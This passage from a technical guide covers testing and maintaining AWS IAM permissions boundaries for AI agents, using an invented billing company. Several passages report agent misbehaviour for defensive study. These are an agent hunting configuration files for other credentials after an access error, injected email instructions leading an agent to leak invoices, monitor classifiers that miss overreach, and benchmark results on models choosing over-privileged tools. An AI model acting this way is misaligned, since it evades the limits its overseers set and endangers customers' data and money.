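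### Inspecting the role

The simplest test is to look at which boundary the role has. Trend Micro's *Set Permissions Boundaries for IAM Identities*, a guide from a security vendor, gives the command:

```
aws iam get-role --role-name billing-agent \
  --query "Role.PermissionsBoundary"
```

The result is `null` if the role has no boundary. Otherwise it includes the boundary's ARN, which the tester should compare with the approved one. The ARN stays the same when somebody edits the policy, so the tester should also compare the text of the default version with the approved text.

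The command is worth running on every role in the account that an agent or its functions use. In August, AWS (2026) released role manager, a feature that automatically creates roles when someone sets up a service in the console. It covers six services, including Lambda. The announcement doesn't mention boundaries, so a company shouldn't assume that these roles have one.

### Simulating requests

IAM's policy simulator calculates whether IAM would allow a request without sending it, so a tester can safely check whether a role could delete a bucket. According to AWS's *How to simulate policies*, the simulator includes a role's boundary by default. It also has a mode for testing a draft boundary before anyone attaches it.

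A refusal in the simulator doesn't prove that the boundary works. At launch, the billing agent's policies grant only four actions, so IAM would refuse to let it delete an invoice even if the role had no boundary. To test the boundary itself, the tester can add an imaginary policy that allows everything. AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy*, the reference page for the command, describes an option for adding policies to a simulation without attaching them to the role:

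```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/billing-agent \
  --policy-input-list '{"Version":"2012-10-17","Statement":
    {"Effect":"Allow","Action":"*","Resource":"*"}}' \
  --action-names s3:ListBucket \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices
```

Since the role's policies now allow every request, anything the simulator still refuses must be outside the boundary, subject to a Deny, or blocked by an SCP. The result here should be `implicitDeny`, and the `AllowedByPermissionsBoundary` field should be `false`. The same command shows what the role could do if someone later granted it every permission.

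The tester can also do the reverse and leave the boundary out. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) demonstrates this option, which AWS added on 30 July 2026. The author set up a user with a policy for reading everything, a second policy that denied `s3:GetObject`, and a boundary that allowed only listing buckets and their contents. He or she then simulated reading a file:

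| Policies left out of the simulation | Result | Boundary allows it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explicit deny | No |
| The denying policy | Implicit deny | No |
| The denying policy and the boundary | Allowed | Not applicable |

After the denying policy was removed, the simulator no longer listed any statement as the cause of the refusal. The cause appeared only in the separate boundary field, so a tester should always read that field.

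The tester also has to give the simulator the values that policy conditions check. The billing agent's boundary, for example, allows email only from the billing address. If the tester doesn't supply a sender address, the simulator returns an implicit deny and a list of the missing values, and the denial is easy to mistake for a fault in the boundary. The tester also has to supply the value of the "team" label, which the role's own policy requires for reading invoices.

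A serious limitation for agents is that the simulator can't include resource-based policies when the identity is a role, so it can't detect a bucket policy that gives the agent's session access outside the boundary. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, it also doesn't support RCPs, and its results can differ from the live account in cases such as role chaining. AWS recommends checking the results there.

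### Checking policies before deployment

IAM Access Analyzer can check a policy's text before anyone deploys it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three checks, and AWS charges for at least part of this checking. One check looks for public access to a resource, but the other two are more useful here.

AWS's *check_access_not_granted* describes a check that takes a policy and a list of actions or resources. It returns PASS if the policy allows none of them and FAIL if it might allow some. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes one that reports whether a new policy allows anything the old one doesn't. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* notes that the checks don't match text patterns or read access logs. A text search for `s3:DeleteObject` would miss a policy that grants it through `s3:*`.

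Neither check accounts for the role's boundary. The first has no input for a boundary, and the second compares only the two documents it receives. If an engineer submits a policy with `s3:*`, the check for deleting invoices fails, even though the boundary would block the deletion.

Because a boundary has the same format as a permissions policy, the company can also run the first check on the boundary's text to confirm that it doesn't allow any forbidden action. It can run the second check with the boundary as the old policy and an engineer's proposed grant as the new one, so that the check fails whenever the grant goes beyond the boundary. This would have flagged the billing agent's grants in months 5, 8 and 10 before deployment, and the role's policies wouldn't have accumulated 183 actions that only the boundary was blocking.

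After deployment, Access Analyzer can also report which users and roles have access to chosen S3 buckets, DynamoDB tables and database snapshots. AWS calls these reports "internal access findings" and updates them daily. *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists permissions boundaries among the policies evaluated, along with resource-based policies, SCPs and RCPs, though the launch announcement doesn't mention boundaries. The findings therefore cover much of what the simulator misses. But AWS describes them as covering users and roles, so they may miss a bucket policy that names only a session, and somebody still has to search the bucket policies for those.

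### Reading denial messages

A real refusal is the best evidence that IAM is applying the boundary. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* gives the wording for each kind of policy. For the billing agent, the two forms would end like this:

```
... because no permissions boundary allows the s3:ListBucket action

... with an explicit deny in a permissions boundary:
arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/billing-agent-boundary
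```

The ARN at the end of the message is new. AWS (2026) announced it in January for explicit denials, and *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* says AWS is adding it to its services gradually. It appears only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy. Some services don't use this message format.

When several kinds of policy deny a request, the error message names only one of them. If it names a permissions policy, it does not show whether the boundary also denied the request. A live test should therefore use a role whose permissions policy allows the action, so that only the boundary can cause a denial. The test should run in a separate test account and try a harmless action, such as listing an empty bucket.

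With these messages, the engineer in month 5 could have seen at once that attaching more S3 permissions was pointless. However, AWS's troubleshooting page tells readers to fix such an error by adding an Allow statement to the boundary. That suits a person who needs access for work, but when an agent gets the error, somebody should first ask whether it should have made the request. A coding agent that follows the page literally would loosen the boundary every time the boundary blocked one of its requests.

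### Which tools take the boundary into account

| Tool | Includes the boundary? | Includes policies on resources? |
|---|---|---|
| `get-role` command | Identifies it, but doesn't evaluate it | No |
| Policy simulator | Yes | Not for roles |
| Custom policy checks | No, they compare or check only the text supplied | Only as separate documents |
| Internal access findings | Yes | Yes, for chosen buckets, tables and snapshots |
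| Denial messages | Yes, if the boundary is the reason given | Yes, because the request is real |

### Acceptance checklist for the billing agent

The invented company runs these tests before launch and again after any change to the boundary or to the engineers' permissions. "Open simulation" means a simulation with the added policy that allows everything. The tests assume that no SCP restricts the role.

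| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run `get-role` on the agent's role | ARN of `billing-agent-boundary` |
| Compare the boundary's default version with the approved text | Identical |
| Simulate the four launch actions with the role's own policies, supplying the team label and the sender's address | All allowed |
| Open simulation of the boundary's seven actions on the billing resources | All allowed |
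| Open simulation of reading a file in an unrelated bucket | Implicit deny, boundary field `false` |
| Open simulation of listing the invoice bucket | Implicit deny, boundary field `false` |
| The same simulation without the boundary | Allowed, which confirms that the boundary was the obstacle |
| Open simulation of sending email from the chief executive's address | Implicit deny, boundary field `false` |
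| Open simulation of deleting an invoice, deleting a table backup and passing a role | Explicit deny for all three |
| Check the boundary's text for the forbidden actions with `check_access_not_granted` | PASS |
| As an engineer in a test account, create a role without a boundary | Refused |
| Repeat with the approved boundary | Role created |
| Simulate removing, replacing and editing the boundary, as an engineer and as the agent's pipeline | Explicit deny every time |
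| Search resource-based policies for the agent's sessions and for wildcard principals | No statement that gives the agent access outside the boundary |
| Read the internal access findings for the invoice and contracts buckets and the customer table | Only the expected actions on the first bucket and the table, and no access to contracts |
| In a test account, list a bucket through a role that has `s3:*` and the boundary | Refused "because no permissions boundary allows" the action |

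## Maintaining boundaries for agents that act without human review

A permissions boundary that passes every test at launch will still be wrong for some tools added later. A tight boundary blocks legitimate new work, so somebody has to change it often, while a loose one seldom interrupts anyone but leaves more permissions for a mistaken or manipulated agent to use.

Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its coding agent, Claude Code, which can run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach). Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Turning off all permission checks avoids this maintenance but gives no protection.

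A company that starts with a loose boundary, planning to tighten it once it knows what the agent does, may never do so. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Illumio who has seen companies plan this, "but that day rarely comes". Companies are reluctant to disrupt an agent that has proved useful. A boundary that is too tight, by contrast, produces errors that somebody has to deal with.

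### When nobody is present

If a tool fails with an access error while an employee is using it, she can ask a colleague for help or do something else. If the billing agent gets the same error at three in the morning, the model's output determines what happens next. The agent may retry, give up, or tell the customer something untrue.

The agent may also look for a way around the error. Anthropic's March post describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If the billing agent found another role's credentials this way, its boundary wouldn't apply to anything it did with them. So a tight boundary is safe only if the agent can't reach other credentials.

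The company therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a denial. Claude Code has a mode in which a second model checks actions and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and prompts the user. If there is no user, it ends the process. The billing company could adopt a similar rule for IAM denials, ending the session after three and passing the customer's message to an employee.

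A loose boundary is also riskier without review. When a person approves each action, an unnecessary permission does harm only if the model makes a bad request and the person lets it through. Without review, a bad request is enough to cause harm. Staff may not notice the damage quickly either. In August, Cequence (2026), which sells security software for agents, published a survey it conducted with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Cequence says the sample was 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of the organisations surveyed, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, though more than half of these caught the problem before it did damage. Only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

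### How many companies have dropped human approval

Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Zorz reported in October 2026, found that 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from concern about unsupervised agents. The 70% figure doesn't measure how risky the actions were.

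JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders, described above, also found that a quarter of organisations require human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier, according to an ITPro article by the company's co-founder.

The largest of these surveys, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covers 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that, for each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% of respondents said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. The five kinds include predictive analytics and older forms of automation, so many of these systems are not agents in the sense used here.

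All three surveys record managers' beliefs about their own organisations, and none shows how many of the unsupervised agents can change anything in a cloud account.

### Forty agents and one new tool a month

A larger invented company shows how much work a tight boundary creates. It has 40 agents, each with its own boundary, and each gains one tool a month. If a tool needs only permissions that the boundary already allows, the engineers can add it themselves. Otherwise the boundary's owner has to review the request, which takes two hours. The monthly work is

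hours = agents × new tools per agent × share that doesn't fit × hours per review.

| Additions that fit the boundary | Reviews a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

The lower share is plausible because only two of the four tools the billing agent gained after launch (the refund and record-editing tools) worked within its boundary.

Suppose one member of the security team spends a day a week on boundaries. That gives her about 32 hours a month, enough for 16 reviews. At eight requests a month, she has time to spare. At 20, four are left over each month, so after a year 48 are waiting and a new request waits three months for review. Engineers would start to question why the agents need boundaries long before then.

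Loosening the boundaries until 80% of additions fit would save 24 hours a month, or 288 a year. At an invented cost of $100 an hour, that is $28,800. If a serious incident would cost the company $1 million, the saving is worthwhile only if looser boundaries raise the yearly chance of an incident by less than about 2.9 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm from delayed tools, which favours looser boundaries. Nobody can estimate the increase in risk precisely, but it clearly depends on which permissions the company adds. Letting an agent list invoices it can already read hardly changes the risk, but letting it delete customer records might.

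A company can also fit more tools within the boundary, without loosening it, by finding out early what access they will need. If the report tool's engineer had mentioned in month 1 that she planned to list the invoice bucket, someone could have decided how to handle that before the tool failed.

### Fewer reviews with shared boundaries

The company could instead divide the 40 agents into eight groups of five, with one boundary per group. Agents in a group do similar work, so several may need the same new permission. Suppose half of the additions still fall outside the boundary, but widening a shared boundary once resolves 2.5 requests on average. The 20 requests then need only eight reviews, which take 16 hours instead of 40.

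However, each widening now applies to five roles, so eight widenings produce 40 increases in individual roles' limits, half of which go to agents that didn't need them. Separate boundaries would have meant 20 increases, all for agents that had requested them.

Widening a shared boundary can immediately give an agent access that its policies already granted but the old boundary blocked. In the earlier example, the billing agent shares a boundary with the reminder agent. The billing agent's policies still allow `dynamodb:*` on all tables, so it could read customers' phone records as soon as the owner widened the boundary. The owner should therefore simulate the change for every role that uses the boundary before widening it.

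### Creep in the boundary itself

Permission creep can affect a role's boundary for the same reasons it affects the role's policies. Each request the owner gets covers one tool and one missing permission, and looks reasonable. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate even when an owner approves every one.

Some of AWS's advice would speed this up. On its troubleshooting page, AWS tells readers to add the missing Allow when a boundary causes a denial, or to remove the Deny statement if the denial is explicit. In a help article, AWS goes further and advises updating the boundary to allow the same actions as the identity's own policy. The article is about administrators who have unexpectedly lost access, and the advice makes sense for them. For an agent, it would make the boundary useless, because if the boundary B allows everything in the permissions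 policies P, then P ∩ B = P, and the boundary no longer limits what those policies grant.

In the billing example, an owner who followed this advice would add `s3:*` to the boundary in month 5, `dynamodb:*` in month 8 and the three deployment actions in month 10. If she also removed the Deny statements that blocked those actions, the role would end the year with the same 190 actions it had without a boundary. The `get-role` command would still show the approved boundary's ARN.

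Claude Code users have similarly loosened their own settings to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Only 5% allowed every command outright, but another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A boundary's owner answers requests rather than prompts, but in both cases a broad permission is the quickest way to stop the interruptions.

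A company can measure creep in its boundaries by recording each quarter how many actions each boundary allows and how many the agent's current tools need. If the number allowed keeps rising faster than the number needed, the owner is probably approving too much.

### Dealing with a denial

A safer procedure makes widening the boundary the last resort:

1. Find out which policy caused the denial and why the agent made the request.
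2. If the request was legitimate, try to solve the problem by changing the tool or the permissions policy.
3. If only a wider boundary will do, get a decision from a named owner, with an expiry date.
4. Review unused permissions every quarter.
5. Narrow the boundary whenever the company retires a tool.

The error message usually identifies the kind of policy that caused a denial, but nobody may be there to read it when an agent runs unattended. AWS offers an automated procedure that collects a role's refused requests from CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, and reports whether each denial was implicit or explicit and which policies were responsible. It also suggests fixes, including adding missing Allow statements, but the company should treat these only as possibilities.

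CloudTrail doesn't record why the agent made the request. To find out, the company needs its own record of which tool was running and what text the model had just read. The pattern of denials also helps. If a new tool fails on every run, an engineer has probably overlooked a permission. If an old tool requests an unfamiliar bucket during one customer's conversation, someone should read that conversation.

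Here is how the invented billing company might handle five denials:

| Denied request | Reason for the request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `lambda:InvokeFunction` on the refund function | The engineers forgot to add the grant | Add it to the permissions policy, since the boundary already allows it |
| `s3:ListBucket` on the invoice bucket | The report tool lists files to find invoice numbers | Rewrite the tool to get the numbers from the customer table |
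| `lambda:CreateFunction` | The deployment tool does a different job from the rest of the agent | Move the tool to a separate agent or release process |
| `s3:GetObject` on the contracts bucket | A customer's email contained an injected instruction | Keep the denial and investigate |
| `dynamodb:DeleteItem` on the customer table | A new tool erases customers' data at their request | Ask the boundary's owner for a decision |

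Only the last request needs a wider boundary. The owner could allow `dynamodb:DeleteItem` on the whole table, or the engineers could write a function that checks for a valid erasure request and deletes one customer's record. With the function, the boundary would only have to allow the agent to call it.

### A named owner and an expiry date

Widening a boundary should involve two people. Illumio's executive argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does, and the head of security for what it can access. At the billing company, the head of customer support would explain why the agent needs to erase records, and the security team would decide whether to allow it. The executive also says that an agent shouldn't be in production if nobody can name its owner. Many companies would fail that test, since only 15% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey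 said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

The owner should record the action and resource, the tool that needs them, the alternatives the engineers tried, and the date the permission expires. The date matters because an unnecessary permission causes no errors that would prompt someone to remove it. With an expiry date, the permission ends unless someone decides to renew it.

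For a short trial, IAM can enforce the expiry date automatically, as a later section explains. For a permanent tool, automatic expiry could break the service overnight, when nobody is there to fix it. A reminder two weeks before the date is safer, provided the owner then renews or removes the permission.

### The quarterly review

AWS recommends reviewing each agent role every quarter to find unused access. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* also recommends checking the findings of IAM Access Analyzer weekly, which can identify permissions that a role hasn't used. It advises reviewing some agents more often than others. A quarterly review might suit an agent that only answers questions, while the billing agent, which pays refunds, could have a monthly one.

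AWS considers both automated analysis and human review necessary. Software can check every role every day, which catches problems earlier than people could by reading hundreds of policies. Human reviewers know whether an unused permission is for a tool that launches next month, which software can't determine. AWS also recommends an immediate alert whenever someone changes an agent's policies or boundary, so that an unauthorised change doesn't go unnoticed until the next review.

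A boundary makes part of the clean-up easier. No working tool can depend on a grant that the boundary blocks, so the engineers can delete the 183 blocked actions from the billing agent's 190 granted actions without breaking anything. Once deleted, those actions can't take effect if someone widens or removes the boundary.

The remaining seven actions need more thought. The owner can remove `s3:PutObject`, which is left over from the report tool, by deleting the "WriteReports" statement from the boundary. If the email tool turns out to save files in the reports folder, she can make the previous version of the boundary the default again. The reviewer should check the list of tools as well as the log to avoid removing a permission that a yearly job needs.

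The review should also cover the boundary itself. AWS's *[AG.SAD.6] Conduct periodic identity and access management reviews* recommends checking whether such guardrails work as intended or need adjusting. A boundary that has blocked nothing for a year may be well chosen or so loose that nothing reaches it. The open simulation described in the previous section can show which is true.

If a quarterly review takes one hour per agent, the company with 40 agents spends another 13 hours a month on average. If 80% of additions fit within the boundary, all the reviews together take about 29 hours a month, which one person can just manage in a day a week. If only 50% fit, they take 53 hours. The company is then likely to drop the quarterly review first, because engineers are waiting for the other reviews but not for this one.

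AWS's five levels of maturity in managing agents' permissions may encourage the same neglect. Level four includes boundaries on every agent role, and level five adds documented reviews with sign-off. A company that follows the levels in order will therefore have boundaries for a while before it has a proper routine for maintaining them.

### People or agents as approvers

Human review is slow and expensive, so the company might let another agent approve changes to boundaries. No published study has tested this directly, but Anthropic has compared how well people and a model approve individual actions.

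Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's second model, a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

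Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work because the projects weren't their own. Still, the gap is very large. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The classifier does worse on realistic mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. This weakness is worrying in a system that approves permissions, because approval depends mainly on whether somebody with authority has agreed.

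Wrongly approving a wider boundary also matters more than wrongly approving a single command, because the wider boundary affects every later session until someone reverses it. An agent that can edit boundaries needs powerful IAM permissions, which makes it an attractive target for prompt injection.

A sensible division is to let software refuse changes but let only people widen a boundary. A deterministic check, such as the policy comparison in the previous section, can establish whether a new grant fits within the boundary. A model can then look for excessive requests and suggest narrower ones. In one case at Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control, but a classifier blocked it. The owner doesn't need to see a request like that. AWS also suggests automating the removal of unused permissions. A mistake there may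 break a tool, but it can't give an agent more access.

Whoever decides on an agent's request should not rely on the agent's explanation. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and the classifier did worse in tests when it saw those messages and the tools' output. Parkinson and colleagues similarly propose showing an owner facts from a trusted system, such as the task and the permissions requested. They also propose combining related requests. In their simulated attack, an injected instruction makes an agent that is supposed to summarise public issues request access to 22 private repositories, one after another. The owner sees one combined request, which is obviously odd, instead of 22 that might each seem plausible. They haven't yet tested whether real owners would notice.

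### Does this only move approval fatigue elsewhere?

If people approve 97% of prompts without much thought, they might do the same with requests to change a boundary. The main difference is that boundary requests are much less frequent. Anthropic says a developer can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts. The company with 40 agents makes at most 20 boundary decisions a month, about one per working day, and allows two hours for each.

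There is some evidence that people take larger, rarer decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

The objection becomes stronger as the number of agents grows. With 400 agents and half of the additions outside the boundary, the company would face 200 reviews a month, or ten every working day. These would take 400 hours, enough work for two and a half full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than an hour for each request, and the reviews might turn into the quick approvals they were supposed to replace. Reviewers will be under pressure to go faster in any case. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said that AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of those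 same people said that how their organisation approves and controls AI needs to be more effective.

The company can check for fatigue by tracking how many requests the owner refuses or narrows and how long she spends on them. If she approves nearly everything within minutes, either the boundaries are too tight or she has stopped reading the requests. To find out which, a colleague could occasionally submit a clearly excessive request, such as permission for the billing agent to delete backups, much as Anthropic's researchers planted a dangerous command among ordinary ones.

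## Harm an agent can do inside its boundary

Even a well-maintained boundary has to allow the actions that the agent's tools need, and the agent can do harm with those actions alone. At launch, the hypothetical billing agent can read any invoice, look up any customer and send email. By month 8 it can also pay refunds and change customers' records. IAM checks each request separately, without considering why the agent is making it, what the agent did earlier or how many times it has already done the same thing.

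### What follows from checking one request at a time

As before, let E be the role's effective permissions, meaning the set of requests that IAM will allow. During a session, the agent makes a series of requests r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. As long as nobody changes the policies, IAM allows the whole series if

r₁ ∈ E, r₂ ∈ E, …, rₙ ∈ E.

IAM tests each request separately, so the agent can make allowed requests in any order and repeat them without limit. The company therefore can't choose an E that permits only one refund per invoice, or one that forbids emails to outsiders once the agent has read customers' records. If E contains the refund request, IAM will allow the thousandth refund as well as the first, and removing the request from E would block both. Policy conditions can test the time or the network address, but they can't count the role's earlier requests, so they don't solve this.

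IAM also checks only part of each request. It can check that an email comes from the billing address, but it doesn't check the text. When the agent calls the refund function, IAM checks which function the agent is calling but not the refund amount, which is in the data passed to the function.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approvals for agents, sorts violations by what a checker must know to catch them. A "local" violation is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, as when an agent sends something to a forbidden recipient. A checker can catch a "cumulative" violation only by connecting the call with earlier events. In the paper's example, an agent transfers a file it derived from raw invoice data, and the checker has to know where the file's contents came from as well as who will receive it.

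### Permitted reads and a permitted email

Suppose the billing agent follows an injected instruction in a customer's email. The customer table is indexed by billing month, so one query returns everyone who received an invoice in March. The agent reads 400 of their invoices and emails a summary to an address outside the company.

| Request | Why IAM allows it | What IAM doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
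| Query the customer table | The account tool needs it | Only one of these customers wrote to the agent |
| Read 400 invoices | The invoice tool needs it | The conversation concerned one invoice |
| Send an email | The sender is the billing address | The text contains other people's data |

The boundary can't list the permitted recipients, because the agent writes to a different customer each time. Shrinking the boundary to remove all the headroom would still have left the disclosure possible, because the agent had all these permissions at launch and its tools needed every one of them. A disclosure can also happen without an attacker, if the agent confuses two customers with the same surname and sends one of them the other's invoice.

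Parkinson and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. They point out that the danger comes from the combination, not from any single call. The billing agent has had all three since its first day. Removing its read access just before it sends an email would not help, because the model already has the data in its context (the text it is working from). A boundary can break the combination only by permanently excluding one of the three. For example, the company could leave `ses:SendEmail` out of the boundary and have a separate program deliver each reply to the address on file.

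### A thousand refunds

A repeated action can do serious damage even if each instance looks normal. For example, the refund function might pay a customer $40 but respond so slowly that the agent's code reports an error to the model. If the model keeps calling the function and the same thing happens each time, the company will have paid out $40,000 after a thousand calls. At five calls a second, this takes less than three and a half minutes. IAM would treat these calls exactly like a thousand correct refunds to different customers. Only the function's own code could check whether it had already refunded the invoice.

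An agent can also get around a restriction on one action by repeating another that is allowed. The billing agent's boundary doesn't allow it to delete customer records, but `dynamodb:UpdateItem` lets it empty almost every field in one record after another. The boundary also denies deleting the table's backups, so the company can restore the data.

Two permitted changes can do more harm together than separately. If the refund function pays into the bank account listed in the customer table, an agent that can edit that field can redirect the next refund. Seven actions form 21 pairs, and an eighth action adds seven more. Most pairs are harmless, but whoever reviews a new permission should check it against everything the agent can already do, especially when it adds a new way to send data or money out of the company.

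### Authorised steps and an unauthorised result

Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that attacks on agents are "emergent" because "harm arises from the composition of authorized actions" and not from any single action. The survey covers 116 papers, but Chu offers this claim as a starting point and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs. Chu also describes attacks in which someone plants material in an agent's memory during one session and the harm follows in a later one, with neither session looking suspicious by itself. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for such attacks, so there is little evidence of how well agents or their safeguards cope with them.

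Several sessions can break a rule together even when each one complies on its own. In the billing example, the agent might send an outside analyst a list of customer numbers with names on Monday and a list of customer numbers with unpaid amounts on Tuesday. Each list might be acceptable alone, but together they show who owes what. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for one class of such violations, a monitor that examines sessions one at a time and never flags a compliant one will detect none of them. A boundary has even less information than such a monitor because it examines single requests.

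Ordinary software can also misuse a combination of permissions, and researchers had established long before AI agents that a system made of secure parts isn't always secure. But people can review a conventional program's sequences of actions in advance, whereas agents can combine tools across organisations, data and levels of trust while they work, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out.

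Defenders of fixed limits can reply that every request in a harmful series still has to be in E. No order or number of requests, then, can reach a resource that E leaves out. Christodorescu and colleagues list narrow permissions among the measures that reduce the "blast radius" of a failure, meaning how far the damage spreads. In month 12, an injected instruction could use the billing agent to delete backups or copy files from almost any bucket if the role had no boundary. With the boundary, the damage is confined to the invoice bucket, the customer table, the billing address and whatever the refund function can do. (Grants outside the boundary's reach, which an earlier section explained, are an exception.)

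Parkinson and colleagues describe a leak that is better evidence for separate credentials for each task than for a fixed boundary. A malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. An access token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this, but such a token suits only one task. A boundary has to cover all of an agent's tasks, so it would probably have allowed more access.

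The two positions are compatible. Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends on which permissions the agent needs. If an agent only reads public price lists, it can do very little harm inside a tight boundary. The permissions the billing agent needs let it read the whole customer list and send it out, so a boundary alone isn't enough.

### Agents that choose a more powerful tool than they need

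An agent may also have two permitted ways to do a task and choose the more powerful one. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the model a task and six tools. Three have modest permissions, while the other three have broader access, change more than necessary or bypass a safeguard. Two language models checked that any of the six could complete the task, and human reviewers then discarded unsuitable scenarios.

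In one scenario, the model must change an employee's manager. One tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, which validates and logs it. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and skips those checks.

In the main test, the modest tools at first return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. The model has five turns to retry, try another tool or stop. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

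Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while three models stayed below 10%. Tool failures made a large difference. Of the 53 scenarios in which GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice, it chose a powerful tool straight away in five, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

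Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained to refuse harmful requests, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at choosing less privileged tools worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and got somewhat different results. They also counted how often a model used a powerful tool at any point, including after it had tried all three modest ones. The table shows the seven models that appear in both studies.

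| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, follow-up | Powerful tool at any point, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

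The follow-up includes four of the six models that exceeded 30% in the original study, and only two of them exceeded it again. Llama's figures differ most between the two studies. In the follow-up, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The exact rates evidently depend on details of the set-up, such as the order of the tools.

The last column is more worrying than the first two. Every modest tool would have worked on a second attempt, so the agents never needed a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful by the original measure but eventually used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios.

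The follow-up also confirms that tool failures drive most of this behaviour, at least in two small Qwen models. The two models chose an over-privileged tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, and in 56.6% and 63.4% when there were failures. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the larger models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most restrained model in both studies, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in the follow-up. It usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. In a billing department, that would leave many customers waiting for an employee.

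Both studies used simulated tools, and real agents often have tools that overlap only partly. The models they tested are also no longer new. The follow-up used a later Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, to label the tools' privileges, but didn't test how that model chooses between tools.

### What this means for headroom

A hurried grant such as `s3:*` can give an agent permissions that its boundary allows but that it didn't have before, and a tool that runs any AWS command can use them all. The agent then has more powerful alternatives to its usual tools, and the two studies suggest that some models will turn to them when a usual tool fails.

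Even a low rate of over-privileged choices adds up. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and its usual tool fails in 1% of them, it would make about 200 over-privileged choices a year after those failures at GPT-5.2's rate in the follow-up. The rate may be higher for cloud work. In the original study, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate was 46.4% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 31.8% overall.

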